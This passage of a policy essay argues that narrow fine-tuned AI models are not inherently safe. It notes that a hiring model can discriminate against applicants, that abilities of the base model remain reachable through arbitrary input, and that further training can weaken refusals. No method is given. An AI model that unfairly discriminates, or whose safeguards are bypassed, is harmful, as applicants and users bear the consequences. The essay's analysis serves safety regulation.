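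Narrowing the task doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to rule out a rare failure, because when no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate depends only on the number of tests. The hiring model can also discriminate against applicants while staying within its task, and deciding whether it has requires a contested judgement about fairness.

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow task also doesn't make it incapable of other things. LinkedIn started from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, so anyone who can send its model arbitrary text may still be able to use some of the original abilities. Further training can also weaken the model's refusals. To confine a model, developers have to restrict its inputs and outputs with surrounding software or leave dangerous material out of the original training data.

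These three comparisons are with models that developers have long since replaced, and they concern tasks that someone could specify in advance. For such tasks, a small model may well be safer and cheaper. But people use general-purpose models in large part for help with problems that nobody anticipated, and a small model cannot replace them for that purpose. As long as companies sell general-purpose models, regulators will have to judge them on evidence that does not guarantee safety.
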